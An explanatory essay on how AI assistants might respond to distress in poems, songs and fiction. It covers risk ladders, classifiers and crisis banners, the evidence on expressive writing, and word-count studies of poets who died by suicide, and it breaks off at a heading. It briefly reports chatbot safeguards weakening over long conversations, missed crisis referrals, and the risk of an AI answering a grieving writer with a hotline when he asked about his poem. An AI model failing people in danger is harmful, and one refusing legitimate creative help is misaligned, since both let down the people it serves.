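# How AI assistants should respond to distress expressed in poems and fiction

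## What must an assistant judge when a user writes creatively about suffering?

People ask general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for help with poems, songs and stories, some of which are about illness, bereavement, self-harm or wanting to die. Most people who ask for this kind of writing are doing creative work or working through an experience, and a few are in danger. The assistant has to answer them all, often with only a few lines to go on and no knowledge of who sent them.

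Five invented cases will serve throughout.

1. A woman in chemotherapy is writing a poem in which her body asks to be let go.
2. A widower has drafted an elegy for his wife, with a line about following her.
3. A 16-year-old wants help with a song about cutting.
4. A novelist asks for a chapter in which a character dies by suicide, and says nothing personal.
5. A user said earlier that they see no way on. Now they want a goodbye poem to relatives, whom they name.

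### The speaker and the author

If the assistant had only the finished texts and ranked the five by how grim their words were, it could easily put the user in the most danger last. The novelist's chapter would probably contain the darkest passage. The goodbye poem might contain nothing dark, just a few affectionate lines to a sister and a father that would suit someone about to emigrate.

The voice that says "I" in a poem or story, which critics call the speaker, need not be the writer's own. Robert Browning wrote "Porphyria's Lover" in the voice of a murderer. In the chemotherapy poem the speaker is a body, and the woman who wrote it may be arguing with it. Poems also use metaphor and exaggeration. "Let go" could mean death, the end of treatment, or one night without nausea, and even a serious wish to stop treatment is different from a wish to kill oneself. Elegists have often promised to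 follow the dead and then gone on living. A novelist who makes a character despair is asserting nothing about his or her own life. If the novelist says nothing about personal matters, that isn't a warning sign, but it offers little reassurance, since a novelist in trouble might be just as silent.

A poem may express its writer's real despair, and the widower may mean his line. People do bring such despair to chatbots, sometimes to nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a woman named Rottenberg. After her death, a friend found months of her conversations with the chatbot on her laptop, nearly 1,800 pages in all. Some people also express despair indirectly. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations on Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. One user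 had a private vocabulary for self-harm and for how close it felt, and the app's automatic detector missed messages that relied on that vocabulary alone. A poet's imagery is somewhat like such a code. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five general-purpose models on 2,046 messages and found that all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly.

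*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Its codebook does not count song lyrics or metaphor as suicidal intent. That rule is reasonable for researchers who need to be sure of what they count, but it would be risky for an assistant. One participant, whose log showed signs of delusional thinking like every other in the sample, tried to found a church and wrote at length in the voice of a prophet, and a reader could learn something about the writer from that adopted voice.

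### How far the thought has gone

If the feeling does belong to the user, the assistant still has to judge how near the danger is. Clinicians roughly rank suicidal thinking by severity, starting with passive ideation, which is a wish to be dead or not to exist, with no thought of bringing it about. Active ideation is thinking of killing oneself. Intent means the person is at least somewhat resolved to act. A plan specifies details such as when and where. Preparation means taking steps towards the act, which can include putting one's affairs in order or writing goodbyes. People don't always go through these stages in order. Someone at acute risk, meaning in danger in the near term, usually shows intent, a plan or preparation as well as ideation.

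Non-suicidal self-injury, which means deliberately hurting one's own body without meaning to die, is separate from the ladder. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that people typically do it to relieve emotional pain, to punish themselves or to feel some control. A person who self-injures can also be suicidal, but the self-injury doesn't establish that they are. Even if every word of it is autobiographical, the 16-year-old's song is evidence of past or present self-injury, and by itself gives little evidence of a wish to die.

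Taken literally, the widower's line could fit either of the two lowest levels, a hope to join his wife in due time or a thought of hastening his death. Unlike in the other cases, the goodbye poem might itself be preparation for suicide, because the user has already said they see no way to go on. If it is, an assistant that writes it would be helping the user prepare.

Much of the research on chatbots uses a coarser scale than this. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues define a crisis as an acute, time-sensitive state that may need urgent support, as distinct from a long-term disorder, but their category of suicidal ideation ranges from "I wish I didn't exist" to an explicit plan. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to posts about suicide, includes a prompt that has the model silently assign each post a risk level before replying. The study counts a post as a crisis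 if the writer expresses thoughts of wanting to die, or has a plan, intent or a past attempt. It also counts a post that combines feelings of being a burden, feelings of being alone or unloved, and a reduced fear of death, pain or self-harm.

That scheme may work well for posts about people's own lives, but it would give wrong results for the five cases. The widower would reach the top level with a single line if the model took the speaker for the writer. The woman in chemotherapy could reach it without having any suicidal thoughts, since someone gravely ill may well feel like a burden, feel cut off from healthy friends and have lost some of the fear of dying.

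### What produces the reply

Training, written guidelines and system prompts all shape what the user sees, and they sometimes conflict. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model during training for appropriate answers. It decides what is appropriate partly from people's feedback and partly from data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. Developers also describe the behaviour they want in documents such as the Model Spec from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a revision that calls for closer attention to indirect signals of suicide or self-harm risk. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

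The remaining layers sit outside the model that writes the reply. A classifier is a small AI model that scans a conversation for a given kind of content. Anthropic runs one that flags possible suicidal ideation and also fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags something, the app shows a crisis banner with helpline details beside the conversation. Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from a separate detection system and does not reappear for about two hours after it is shown. OpenAI also uses classifiers to automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training, according to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

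So the novelist might receive a well-made chapter from Claude with a helpline banner next to it. The banner would mean that the chapter was about suicide, not that the assistant had judged the novelist to be at risk.

Which layers apply to the 16-year-old depends on what the company knows about the account. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and switches it on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. It is the same underlying product with different settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers who had registered as adults never got the teen version, even after telling the chatbot that they were 13. A teenager who mentions being 16 while asking for a chorus may therefore still be using the adult product.

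The fifth case depends on memory. If the user said a few messages ago that they saw no way to go on, the model still has that message. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken over a long exchange. A model that offers a hotline at the first mention of intent may give an answer it should not many messages later. If the user made the remark in another conversation last week, a model without a record of it would have only the request for a poem. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy called "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

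### Two ways to be wrong

An assistant or detector can miss a crisis by treating a person in danger as safe, or raise a false alarm by treating a person in no danger as at risk. Detectors commonly score each conversation, and somebody has to choose the score at which the system acts. Lowering that threshold catches more people in danger, but it also flags more people who are safe and writing elegies.

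Stamatis and colleagues raised such a threshold on real conversations. They had a language model check each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. For 10,000 conversations from September 2025, they followed up any that the model flagged even once. Clinicians read the 276 that the app's own classifier had not already caught, and found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 231 of them, about five in six. For 10,000 conversations from December, the researchers required at least three flags. Clinicians then had only 68 to read, of which 33 were false alarms. The stricter rule seems to have done little harm in this instance, since the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags included no confirmed case of a person at risk going without crisis resources.

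They also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing the judge's verdicts. Six contained real suicidal or self-injury content. The judge, at the stricter setting, had flagged all six and five others. With only six cases, the true catch rate could be as low as 54% by their calculation, but the proportion of false alarms is typical of a search for something rare. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones if the disease is rare enough.

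The right threshold for flagging a message depends on what happens after the flag. Stamatis and colleagues favoured catching more cases because a clinician would read whatever the judge flagged. Moore and colleagues wanted the messages they counted to be real instances, so they set a stricter threshold for codes that concerned harm. Their annotating model scored each message from 0 to 10, and they accepted only a nine or above for those codes, compared with seven for most others. Anthropic says it would rather show its banner to people who do not need it than miss someone who does. That seems right for a banner, which the novelist can dismiss with a click. It is harder to defend for the reply itself, where a false alarm could mean that the widower gets a helpline number instead of an answer about his third stanza.

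The trade-off is strict only when a detector's information is fixed. More information, from earlier messages or from asking the user, can reduce both errors at the same time. In its own tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in safe responses after training ChatGPT to use earlier context. When it tried the safety summaries in everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. There is also a limit to how precisely an error can be defined. Clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

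After ChatGPT for Teens launched, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that the chatbot failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals its testers thought were warranted, across the mental health conditions they tried.

### How many people this concerns

The most widely cited figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The figures differ in scope as well as unit, since the share of users leaves out people whose thoughts stop at ideation. OpenAI warned that both might change materially as its methods improved. NPR was still using the 0.15% figure in August 2026. OpenAI has since claimed more than a billion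 weekly users, so if the rate has held, it now represents about 1.5 million people a week.

Many more people use these tools for ordinary distress. NPR cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. It also cites a 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* that put the share among teenagers and young adults as high as one in five.

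The number of creative requests is unknown. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from OpenAI's data that writing of every kind now makes up about a fifth of requests, behind practical advice at 28.1%. That share includes cover letters as well as elegies. Public records of harm are even more limited. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when users in the United States come to them for support. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, yielded one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025 after duplicates and composite stories were removed.

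## Does writing about suffering help the writer?

If writing about suffering helps people, an assistant that refuses to help the widower with his elegy deprives him of that benefit as well as the poem. Psychologists have tested a version of this idea in hundreds of controlled studies, nearly all of them on expressive writing. In these studies, people write privately about their deepest thoughts and feelings on a hard experience, usually for 15 or 20 minutes on a few separate days, without worrying about spelling or style. On average, this seems to help a little with some things, but its lasting effect on depression is small at most. Poems and short stories also differ from the kind of writing most of these researchers studied.

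### The first experiment

The method comes from Pennebaker and Beall's *Confronting a Traumatic Event* (1986). They randomly assigned 46 healthy psychology students to four groups, and each student wrote alone in a cubicle for 15 minutes on four consecutive evenings. The control group described trivial things such as their shoes or their living room. The other three groups wrote about traumatic events in their own lives. One group gave only the facts, one only their feelings, and one both. The students left their essays in a box, marked with a number instead of a name, and nobody replied to them.

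The researchers assigned the writing topics at random, so the groups should have differed only by chance at the start. The control group also had the same 15 minutes of quiet and the same attention from the researchers, so neither could explain a difference between the groups.

About a quarter of the essays dealt with a death, and one man reported that he had considered suicide because he thought he had disappointed his parents. Writing about trauma made the students feel worse at first. In the group that wrote about both facts and feelings, the total score for negative moods rose by 3.8 points over an average session, while the controls' score fell by one point. Pennebaker and Beall took this as evidence against the simple theory that venting feelings leaves a person relaxed.

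The benefit came later and was to physical health. Pennebaker and Beall counted each student's visits to the campus health centre for illness between late August and the experiment in mid-November, and again over the following six months. The group that wrote about both facts and feelings averaged 0.54 visits in each period, while the controls' average rose from 0.33 to 1.33. The second period was more than twice as long and ran through the winter, so one would expect a rise, and only the facts-and-feelings group's average did not go up. But the numbers are small. The 11 students in that group made six visits before the experiment and six after, while the 12 controls made four before and 16 after, so a bad cold going round one dormitory could have changed the result. Students who wrote only about their feelings, perhaps the nearest thing to writing a lyric poem, went to the health centre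 about as often as the controls.

Pennebaker and Beall were cautious about their results. They had told the students at the end that writing might improve health, which could have made some slower to see a doctor. Some students also took up writing on their own afterwards. Most of those who reported a lasting effect described it warmly, but one wrote, "It made me think a lot—But I'm still in the same situation."

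### What later trials found

To combine studies that measured different things, researchers convert each result into an effect size. This is the difference between the average writer and the average control, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. An effect size can also be expressed as how often a randomly chosen writer does better than a randomly chosen control. If writing has no effect, this happens 50 times in 100.

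Joshua Smyth's 1998 meta-analysis pooled 13 studies and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation, which he thought comparable to that of other psychological treatments. Frattaroli's *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (2006) pooled 146 randomised studies, including many dissertations, and found an average benefit less than a third as large. She also used a random-effects method, which allows the true effect to differ between studies and so makes it safer to generalise from the result.

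*Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) covered only depression, in 39 trials with about 4,000 participants. It excluded trials that had recruited people because of physical illness or trauma. A more recent meta-analysis (Guo, 2023) covered depression, anxiety and stress, and found a small but significant benefit, according to Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*.

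| Analysis | What it pooled | Effect size in favour of writing | How often the writer does better, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth, 1998 | 13 studies, all outcomes | 0.47 in *The Utility of Verbal Therapy for Pediatric Cancer Patients and Survivors*, 0.49 in Reinhold and colleagues | 63 or 64 |
| Frattaroli, 2006 | 146 studies, all outcomes | 0.15 | 54 |
| Reinhold and colleagues, straight after writing | 22 comparisons, depressive symptoms | 0.09 | 53 |
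| Reinhold and colleagues, about six months later | 61 comparisons, depressive symptoms | 0.03, not significant | 51 |
| Guo, 2023 | 31 trials, depression, anxiety and stress | 0.12 | 53 |

The figures in the last column depend on scores following a roughly bell-shaped curve. By any of the later figures, someone who has done the writing has only a slightly better than even chance of being better off than someone who hasn't.

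It is hard to say whether writing has a tiny effect on depression or none. The margin of error around Reinhold and colleagues' six-month estimate ran from 0.16 in favour of writing to 0.09 against it, which easily included Guo's estimate. When they dropped one trial with a suspiciously large benefit, the range narrowed to between 0.03 in favour and 0.06 against, which no longer included Guo's estimate.

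Frattaroli argued that even a small benefit is worthwhile when writing is free and people can do it by themselves. That seems fair, provided the average doesn't hide harm to some people. Reinhold and colleagues suspected that some participants benefit and many others do not, because scores within the trials varied widely. That is weak evidence, since depression scores vary whether or not anyone writes. They also found somewhat larger effects in trials with more sessions, by about 0.03 per extra session, and in trials with a specific topic, by about 0.1.

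Writing seems to help more when it is part of treatment. Reinhold and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nine studies in which trained therapists used writing with people diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder and worked with them on what they wrote. The effect size was 0.81, which means a treated person would do better than an untreated one about 72 times in 100.

Results in particular groups are mixed. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals* (2026) reviews seven studies of hospital and other care staff. Depressive and post-traumatic symptoms improved most consistently, while anxiety changed less. In 11 trials with 1,188 participants from Asian populations, writing had no significant effect on quality of life. A meta-analysis of 21 studies of people aged 10 to 18 found an average effect size of 0.13. If that applied to the 16-year-old with the song, they would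 have about a 54% chance of doing better than a classmate who wrote nothing personal.

### Illness

The research is a closer match for the woman in chemotherapy, since several dozen studies have examined expressive writing in cancer patients. *Effect of Expressive Writing Intervention on Health Outcomes in Breast Cancer Patients* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2015) pooled 11 trials and found no significant effect on negative mood in the first three months. It also found no psychological benefit in the five trials that followed patients for longer. In one trial, patients who were asked to look for something good in the experience did report less negative mood.

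A larger review, published in 2024, covered 34 studies with 4,316 patients, and 21 of the studies concerned women with breast cancer. Patients who wrote reported less fatigue, with an effect size of 0.3. This means that a randomly chosen patient who wrote would be less tired than a randomly chosen patient in the control group about 58 times in 100. Patients who wrote also scored better on one measure of mood and on physical quality of life. Their anxiety, depression and overall quality of life did not improve significantly.

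Less fatigue would matter a good deal to someone in chemotherapy. But patients rate their own tiredness and know whether they have been writing about their fears or their daily routine, so some of the difference may come from expecting to feel better. The reviewers also criticized the uneven methods, a problem that affects research on other illnesses too. *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain* (2026) identifies five studies that used Pennebaker and Beall's procedure unchanged and seven that altered it, for example by asking people to write about their rheumatic disease or to reappraise a stressful event. When results differ, it's hard to tell whether the illness or the instructions are responsible.

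*Expressive writing interventions in patients with cancer* (Watson, Peng and colleagues, 2025) notes that hospitals have not widely made expressive writing part of cancer care. On this evidence, an assistant should not tell the woman that her poem will treat her depression, but it also has no reason to think the poem will harm her.

### Grief

The best-known trial in bereaved people found no benefit from writing. In *Does disclosure of emotions facilitate recovery from bereavement?*, Stroebe, Stroebe and colleagues (2002) first followed 128 widowed people for two years and saw little sign that those who talked more about their loss later felt less distress. Because everyday talk might have been mostly brooding, they also ran an experiment.

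In one trial, 119 people who had lost a husband or wife four to eight months earlier completed the first stage. Some kept a diary for seven days, writing for 10 to 30 minutes a day about their feelings, the practical problems the death had caused, or both. The rest kept no diary. Six months later, participants in general had fewer intrusive thoughts about the death, avoided reminders of it less, and saw the doctor less often, but the diary-keepers had improved no more than the others. This was true whether or not the death had been sudden, and however much the person had already talked about it. With five groups of about two dozen people each, the trial could have missed a small benefit, but the results showed no sign of a large one.

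People who wrote nothing also improved, so an improvement in a study without a control group may not be due to the writing. One such study, *Reminiscence and grief resolution through online journalling* (2025), followed people who used a memorial website called the Living Memory Home. It reports that their symptoms of prolonged grief fell after a week of journalling and were still lower a month later. They had been bereaved for almost five years on average, so ordinary recovery is unlikely to explain a drop in that particular week. However, people may sign up for such a site when they feel especially bad and feel better soon afterwards in any case. The study does offer some reassurance that prompting people to remember did not make their grief worse.

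Later researchers wondered whether the instructions had been too vague, or the participants had not been distressed enough. Van der Houwen, Schut and colleagues (2010), in *The efficacy of a brief internet-based self-help intervention for the bereaved*, recruited people who were still significantly distressed by their loss. They gave 460 of them structured writing tasks and put 297 on a waiting list. Participants who wrote became less lonely and their mood improved, partly because they ruminated less, but their grief and depression did not change.

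A smaller trial had more hopeful results. It split 68 bereaved students into four groups of about 17, and each student wrote for 20 minutes on three occasions. One group had the usual open instructions, one wrote on a neutral topic, one tried to make sense of the death, and one tried to describe anything good that had come of it. Three months later, the trial showed benefits for prolonged grief, depression and post-traumatic stress, and writing about something good appeared to work best. These results are promising but need repeating because the groups were small.

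Lichtenthal and Neimeyer, in *Directed journaling to facilitate meaning-making*, advise therapists against exercises that look for the good in a death when people are in intense, acute grief, because they may find the suggestion offensive. An assistant that steered the widower's elegy towards what he had gained would ignore that advice and probably spoil the elegy.

*Care of Bereaved Persons* (Ahluwalia, Bandini and Maglione, 2026) reviewed 169 randomised trials of help for bereaved people. The reviewers had moderate confidence that individual psychotherapy reduces grief and depression. Writing was among the approaches that had conflicting results, showed no benefit or had too little evidence to judge. One psychiatrist who rated the review for other clinicians asked why normal grief should need treatment.

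The widower who asked for help with a poem about his wife doesn't need a medical reason to write it, and the trials don't provide one. He may want to read it to their children or simply to get it right. Bereaved people often value sharing their feelings because it brings them closer to others, whether or not it relieves any symptoms.

### From private notes to poems and fiction

Participants in these experiments usually write about real events, for no reader, and they don't revise. A poet or novelist may invent the events, write in someone else's voice, rework a line for a week and hope that strangers will read the work. Any of these differences could strengthen or weaken the effect.

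Greenberg, Wortman and Stone (1996) tested whether writing about an imaginary trauma helps the writer. They recruited female students who had been through a trauma. Some wrote about it, others wrote about an imaginary trauma as if it had happened to them, based on other participants' real experiences, and a control group wrote about trivial events. Over the next month, both trauma groups saw a doctor for illness less often than the controls. The women who wrote about their own traumas felt more depressed immediately afterwards than those who wrote about imaginary ones, and they later reported more fatigue and avoidance.

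In this experiment, writing about invented suffering did about as much for health as writing about real suffering, with less emotional strain. That is encouraging for a songwriter who gives their own trouble to a made-up character. It may not apply to the novelist, who may have no trauma of their own, because all the women in the experiment had one to think about while they invented another. The experiment also measured health by doctor visits, the measure that had looked best in small early studies, and a single experiment with students is weak evidence.

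Writers can also step back from a real experience without inventing anything, which psychologists call self-distancing. They might look at the event as an observer would or write about themselves as "she" or "he". In one small trial, 31 people with elevated grief wrote for 15 minutes a day on three days, 16 from a distanced perspective and 15 from inside the experience. Grief symptoms fell in both groups, but only the distanced writers ruminated less about their loss.

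In another study, the amount of distancing language in people's essays accounted for 24% of the variation in how far their depressive symptoms had fallen three months later. People who are already recovering may find it easier to write with distance, so the language could be a sign of improvement rather than its cause. Still, the finding is some reason not to treat an invented speaker as evasion. The woman in chemotherapy writes in the voice of her body, and that may be what makes the subject bearable to write about.

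Writing may help the writer more when it is also meant to help readers. In an experiment with 178 bereaved young adults, some did "expressive helping", writing about an experience partly to help others who face it. Two months later, their well-being and grief-related distress had improved more than those of participants who did ordinary expressive writing. Published poems about illness are often meant to help others too.

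Studies of poetry itself tend to be small and lack good comparisons. In *Effects of a Poetry Intervention on Emotional Wellbeing in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, Delamerced and colleagues (2021) had 44 children in hospital read and write poems. The children reported less fear, sadness, anger, worry and tiredness afterwards. But because the study compared the same children before and after, it can't rule out that any pleasant activity with a friendly adult would have made them feel better.

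### How writing might help, and how it might hurt

Greenberg and colleagues' result challenges the oldest explanation of why writing helps. Pennebaker and Beall thought that holding back thoughts and feelings is physical work that wears down the body over time, and that writing them down ends the strain. That doesn't easily explain why writing about a stranger's trauma would help, since the writer isn't revealing anything they have held back.

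A second theory is that writing works like exposure therapy. The writer repeatedly faces a painful memory in safety, and it gradually becomes less distressing. If so, the bad mood after the first session is part of the process, and a single poem would probably not be enough to help.

Pennebaker came to favour a third idea, that writing helps people form a coherent account of what happened. He and colleagues found that participants who benefited had used more causal words, such as "because", and more insight words, such as "realise", in their essays, and that their use of these words often rose by the final day. People who were coping better for other reasons might also write that way, so Smyth and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment. They asked some participants to write about a trauma as a story and others to write about it in fragments. Only those who wrote a story did better than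 the controls, in that illness restricted their activities less.

It isn't obvious what this means for poems. Many good poems have no story and rarely use words like "because", but a poet who spends an afternoon deciding which image comes last is also putting an experience in order. Greenberg and colleagues discuss another possibility, an "optimum distance" from one's emotions, close enough to feel them without being overwhelmed. Verse form and an invented speaker could plausibly help with that. Reinhold and colleagues conclude from earlier reviews that no single theory fully explains the effect and that several probably contribute.

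The opposite danger is rumination, passively going over the same painful thoughts without getting anywhere. Stroebe and colleagues distinguish it from grief work, an active effort to come to terms with a loss. The two can look alike from outside, since both can produce a lot of writing. *Experiences of Norwegian Mothers Attending an Online Course of Therapeutic Writing*, about women whose child had died unexpectedly, warns that some kinds of free writing may encourage rumination, so it recommends combining free writing with directed exercises.

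In *Expressive writing can impede emotional recovery following marital separation*, Sbarra, Boals and colleagues (2013) studied recently separated adults. Those who were already searching hard for the meaning of the break-up did worse months later if they had written about their feelings, while similar people who had written about neutral things did well. The neutral task may have given them a rest from the subject.

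Yet writing sometimes reduces rumination, as it did for the mourners in van der Houwen and colleagues' study. *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* describes an earlier trial in which three 20-minute sessions lowered depression. How people approach the task seems to matter. In *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023) investigated why the benefits are hard to reproduce. They found better outcomes when the instructions encouraged people to accept their emotions and when the writers were more engaged.

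If these results hold up, the darkness of a text is a poor guide to whether writing it helps the writer. A more useful sign would be whether the writing changes over time. Someone whose fifth draft contains a thought missing from the first may be benefiting more than someone who has written the same despairing verse every night for a month.

### People at risk

Most of this research involved people in no particular danger. Students made up 61% of the participants in Reinhold and colleagues' trials, and only 6% had major depression as their main diagnosis. A null or slightly positive average effect in such a group doesn't show how writing affects someone who is thinking of suicide.

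Lillian Range and Susan Kovac studied people closer to that situation. In 2000 they reported an experiment with 40 students who had lost someone to suicide. Those who wrote about the death later had less of the grief specific to suicide, such as a sense of rejection, than those who wrote about trivial things, but the groups did not differ in general grief. *Does writing about suicidal thoughts and feelings reduce them?* (Kovac and Range, 2002) is the most relevant study here. In it, students who reported suicidal thoughts wrote on four days. Those who wrote about the thoughts showed no clear reduction in them compared with those who wrote about something neutral. Reinhold and colleagues list this experiment among several in which negative feelings rose over the writing sessions.

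For the 16-year-old, the closest evidence is a randomised trial by Hooley, Fox and colleagues (2018), *Novel online daily diary interventions for nonsuicidal self-injury*. They recruited 144 people who had recently injured themselves and asked them to write online every day for four weeks. One group wrote about something they valued in themselves, another did expressive writing, and a third recorded the events of the day. Self-injury became less frequent in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them. Writing about one's own good qualities reduced self-criticism more than the other two kinds of writing did.

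A month of expressive writing produced no visible surge in self-injury among the trial's participants, who were already prone to it. The trial doesn't show that keeping any diary reduces self-injury, because everyone in it wrote something, and people often join such a study during a bad spell that would have eased anyway. It also doesn't show how much it matters that a song about cutting, unlike a private diary, has a chorus and possibly an audience.

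The temporary drop in mood also matters more for someone in danger. Pennebaker and Beall's students felt sadder for an evening, but for a person at acute risk, feeling worse for an evening might itself be dangerous, and an average health benefit over the next six months would not make that evening safer. Therapists who use writing in trauma treatment can notice such a drop and respond to it, but a person writing alone at night has nobody there to do so.

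None of this research supports writing the goodbye poem in the fifth case. In expressive writing, people explore what they think and feel, and the text isn't meant for a relative to read. The user in this case has said that they see no way forward, and wants a finished message to named people. If the poem is preparation for suicide, it only superficially resembles a therapeutic exercise.

### When an AI writes the text or replies to it

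Pennebaker and Beall's students did all their own writing and got no reply, whereas an assistant replies and can do some of the writing. If the woman in chemotherapy has written 12 lines and asks which image is weakest, she is still working out what she wants to say, with an editor's help. If she types one sentence and receives 20 polished lines, the assistant has done the organising, which may have been the useful part. She might still recognise herself in the result and be moved by it, as people are by poems they didn't write, but the expressive-writing trials don't measure the benefits of reading.

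In *DiaryMate* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2024), 24 people kept a journal for ten days with a tool that used a language model to suggest sentences. The suggestions helped them look at their experiences from different angles, but they also relied on the tool too much and often preferred its descriptions of their emotions to their own. This is a particular worry in poems about illness or grief, where a writer can easily accept a line because it is fluent, even if it isn't true. For example, someone who accepts "my heart is an empty house" may never write that he is mostly angry.

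An AI can instead ask questions and leave the writing to the person. The MindScape app, which Nepal and colleagues described in 2024, used data from students' phones, such as their sleep and social activity, to write personalised journalling prompts. Over eight weeks, its 20 users reported better mood and less loneliness, anxiety and depression. The study had no control group, so its results are open to the same doubts as those of the Living Memory Home. The approach still fits the finding that specific topics work slightly better than open instructions.

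*Letter-writing to the deceased among family caregivers of individuals living with dementia* (2025) explores how technology might support relatives who write to someone they have lost. Such a letter is very close to an elegy. A model could either help the relative write it or reply in the dead person's voice. Evidence about unanswered letters wouldn't show that such replies are safe.

The strong results from therapist-led writing may not extend to a chatbot's replies, because the therapists in those trials were trained, followed a treatment designed for post-traumatic stress disorder and knew whom they were treating. A general-purpose assistant that praises every stanza gives feedback only in a much weaker sense. A reply can also return the writer's attention to the subject when they were ready to leave it, which is a risk for anyone inclined to ruminate.

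Writing to an AI assistant also changes how private the writing is. Instructions for expressive writing usually promise complete confidentiality, and the original explanation for its benefits depended on people saying what they had been holding back. Writers who know that a classifier is scanning the conversation, or who have just seen a crisis banner, may leave out the thought they most needed to write down. Others will tell a machine things they would tell no one else, as Rottenberg did.

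Time limits are easy to overlook. Writing sessions in Pennebaker and Beall's experiment ended after 15 minutes, but a conversation with an assistant can go on all night, and the assistant can produce a new version of the same poem every few seconds.

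## Can danger be read from the text alone?

Danger usually can't be read from the text alone, at least not from a single poem or story. A reader can learn a good deal from an explicit plan, but people close to suicide don't reliably write darker texts than other people, and most dark texts probably come from people in no danger. Researchers have looked for subtler signs for decades, first by counting words and more recently with language models, but the results are weaker than they first appear.

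### Poets and songwriters

In 2001 Shannon Wiltsey Stirman and James Pennebaker compared about 300 poems by 18 poets. Nine of the poets had died by suicide, including Sylvia Plath, Anne Sexton and John Berryman. The researchers matched each of the nine with a poet of the same nationality who had not died by suicide, pairing Plath with Denise Levertov and Sexton with Adrienne Rich. They took poems from early, middle and late in each poet's career and used a computer program to count words in categories such as pronouns, emotions and death.

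Stirman and Pennebaker tested two theories of suicide by studying poets' language. If suicide follows a long period of hopelessness, the poets who killed themselves should have used more words about sadness and death. If it follows withdrawal from other people, they should have written more about themselves and less about others. According to UT Austin News' *The language of poets could serve as linguistic predictors of suicide* (2001), the poets who killed themselves used "I" more often and mentioned other people less. Both groups used more positive words than negative ones, and they did not differ in sad or happy words, so a reader could not have used gloom to tell which of these poets would kill themselves. PsyBlog's *Why Attempt Suicide?* concludes that the poems did not support the hopelessness theory, but adds that Stirman and Pennebaker regarded such a small study as exploratory.

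The difference in the use of "I" doesn't help an assistant much either. Pennebaker said it held throughout the poets' careers, "not just as they are approaching suicide". Berryman was publishing poems more than 30 years before his death, and a sign that was present all along can't show whether someone is in danger now. The program also counted every "I" as the poet's own, which would be a mistake with the chemotherapy poem.

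Lightman, McCarthy and colleagues (2007), in *Using Computational Text Analysis Tools to Compare the Lyrics*, tried the same approach on songs. They took 35 songs by each of 16 men and paired each of the eight who had died by suicide with one who had not, matching them as closely as they could for genre, age, fame, mental health, addiction and other characteristics. This time the groups did not differ in their use of "I", "me" and "my", which together made up about 7.5% of the words in both. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, death-related words were less common in the songs of the men who had died by suicide, at 0.25% of words against 0.43%.

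The researchers wondered whether writing about death had helped the surviving songwriters, though they accepted that their data couldn't show it. The result could also be due to chance. They made 14 comparisons, which made a false positive more likely, and they treated every song as separate evidence, although the 280 songs in each group came from only eight people. One songwriter who often wrote about death could have shifted the average.

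Even a real difference between the groups would be little help in judging one song. In these lyrics, the share of first-person words typically varied from song to song by more than five percentage points. If the two groups' averages had differed by one point, their songs' shares would still have overlapped almost completely, and a high count in the 16-year-old's chorus would be almost no evidence of which group it resembled.

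Mulholland and Quinn (2013), in *Suicidal Tendencies*, tried to tell from individual songs whether the lyricist had died by suicide. They trained software on 533 songs, using 87 features of vocabulary and grammar, and tested it on 109 songs by nine other lyricists. Their best algorithm was right 70.6% of the time, whereas answering "no" for every song would have been right 57.7% of the time. The algorithm missed 17 of the 46 songs by men who had died by suicide and wrongly flagged 15 of the other 63. Mulholland and Quinn did not consider this satisfactory.

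They also pointed out that nobody can be sure a living songwriter belongs in the safe group. Lightman and colleagues had matched Kurt Cobain with Chris Cornell, who had no reported suicide attempts at the time. Cornell died by suicide ten years after their paper appeared.

### Farewell notes

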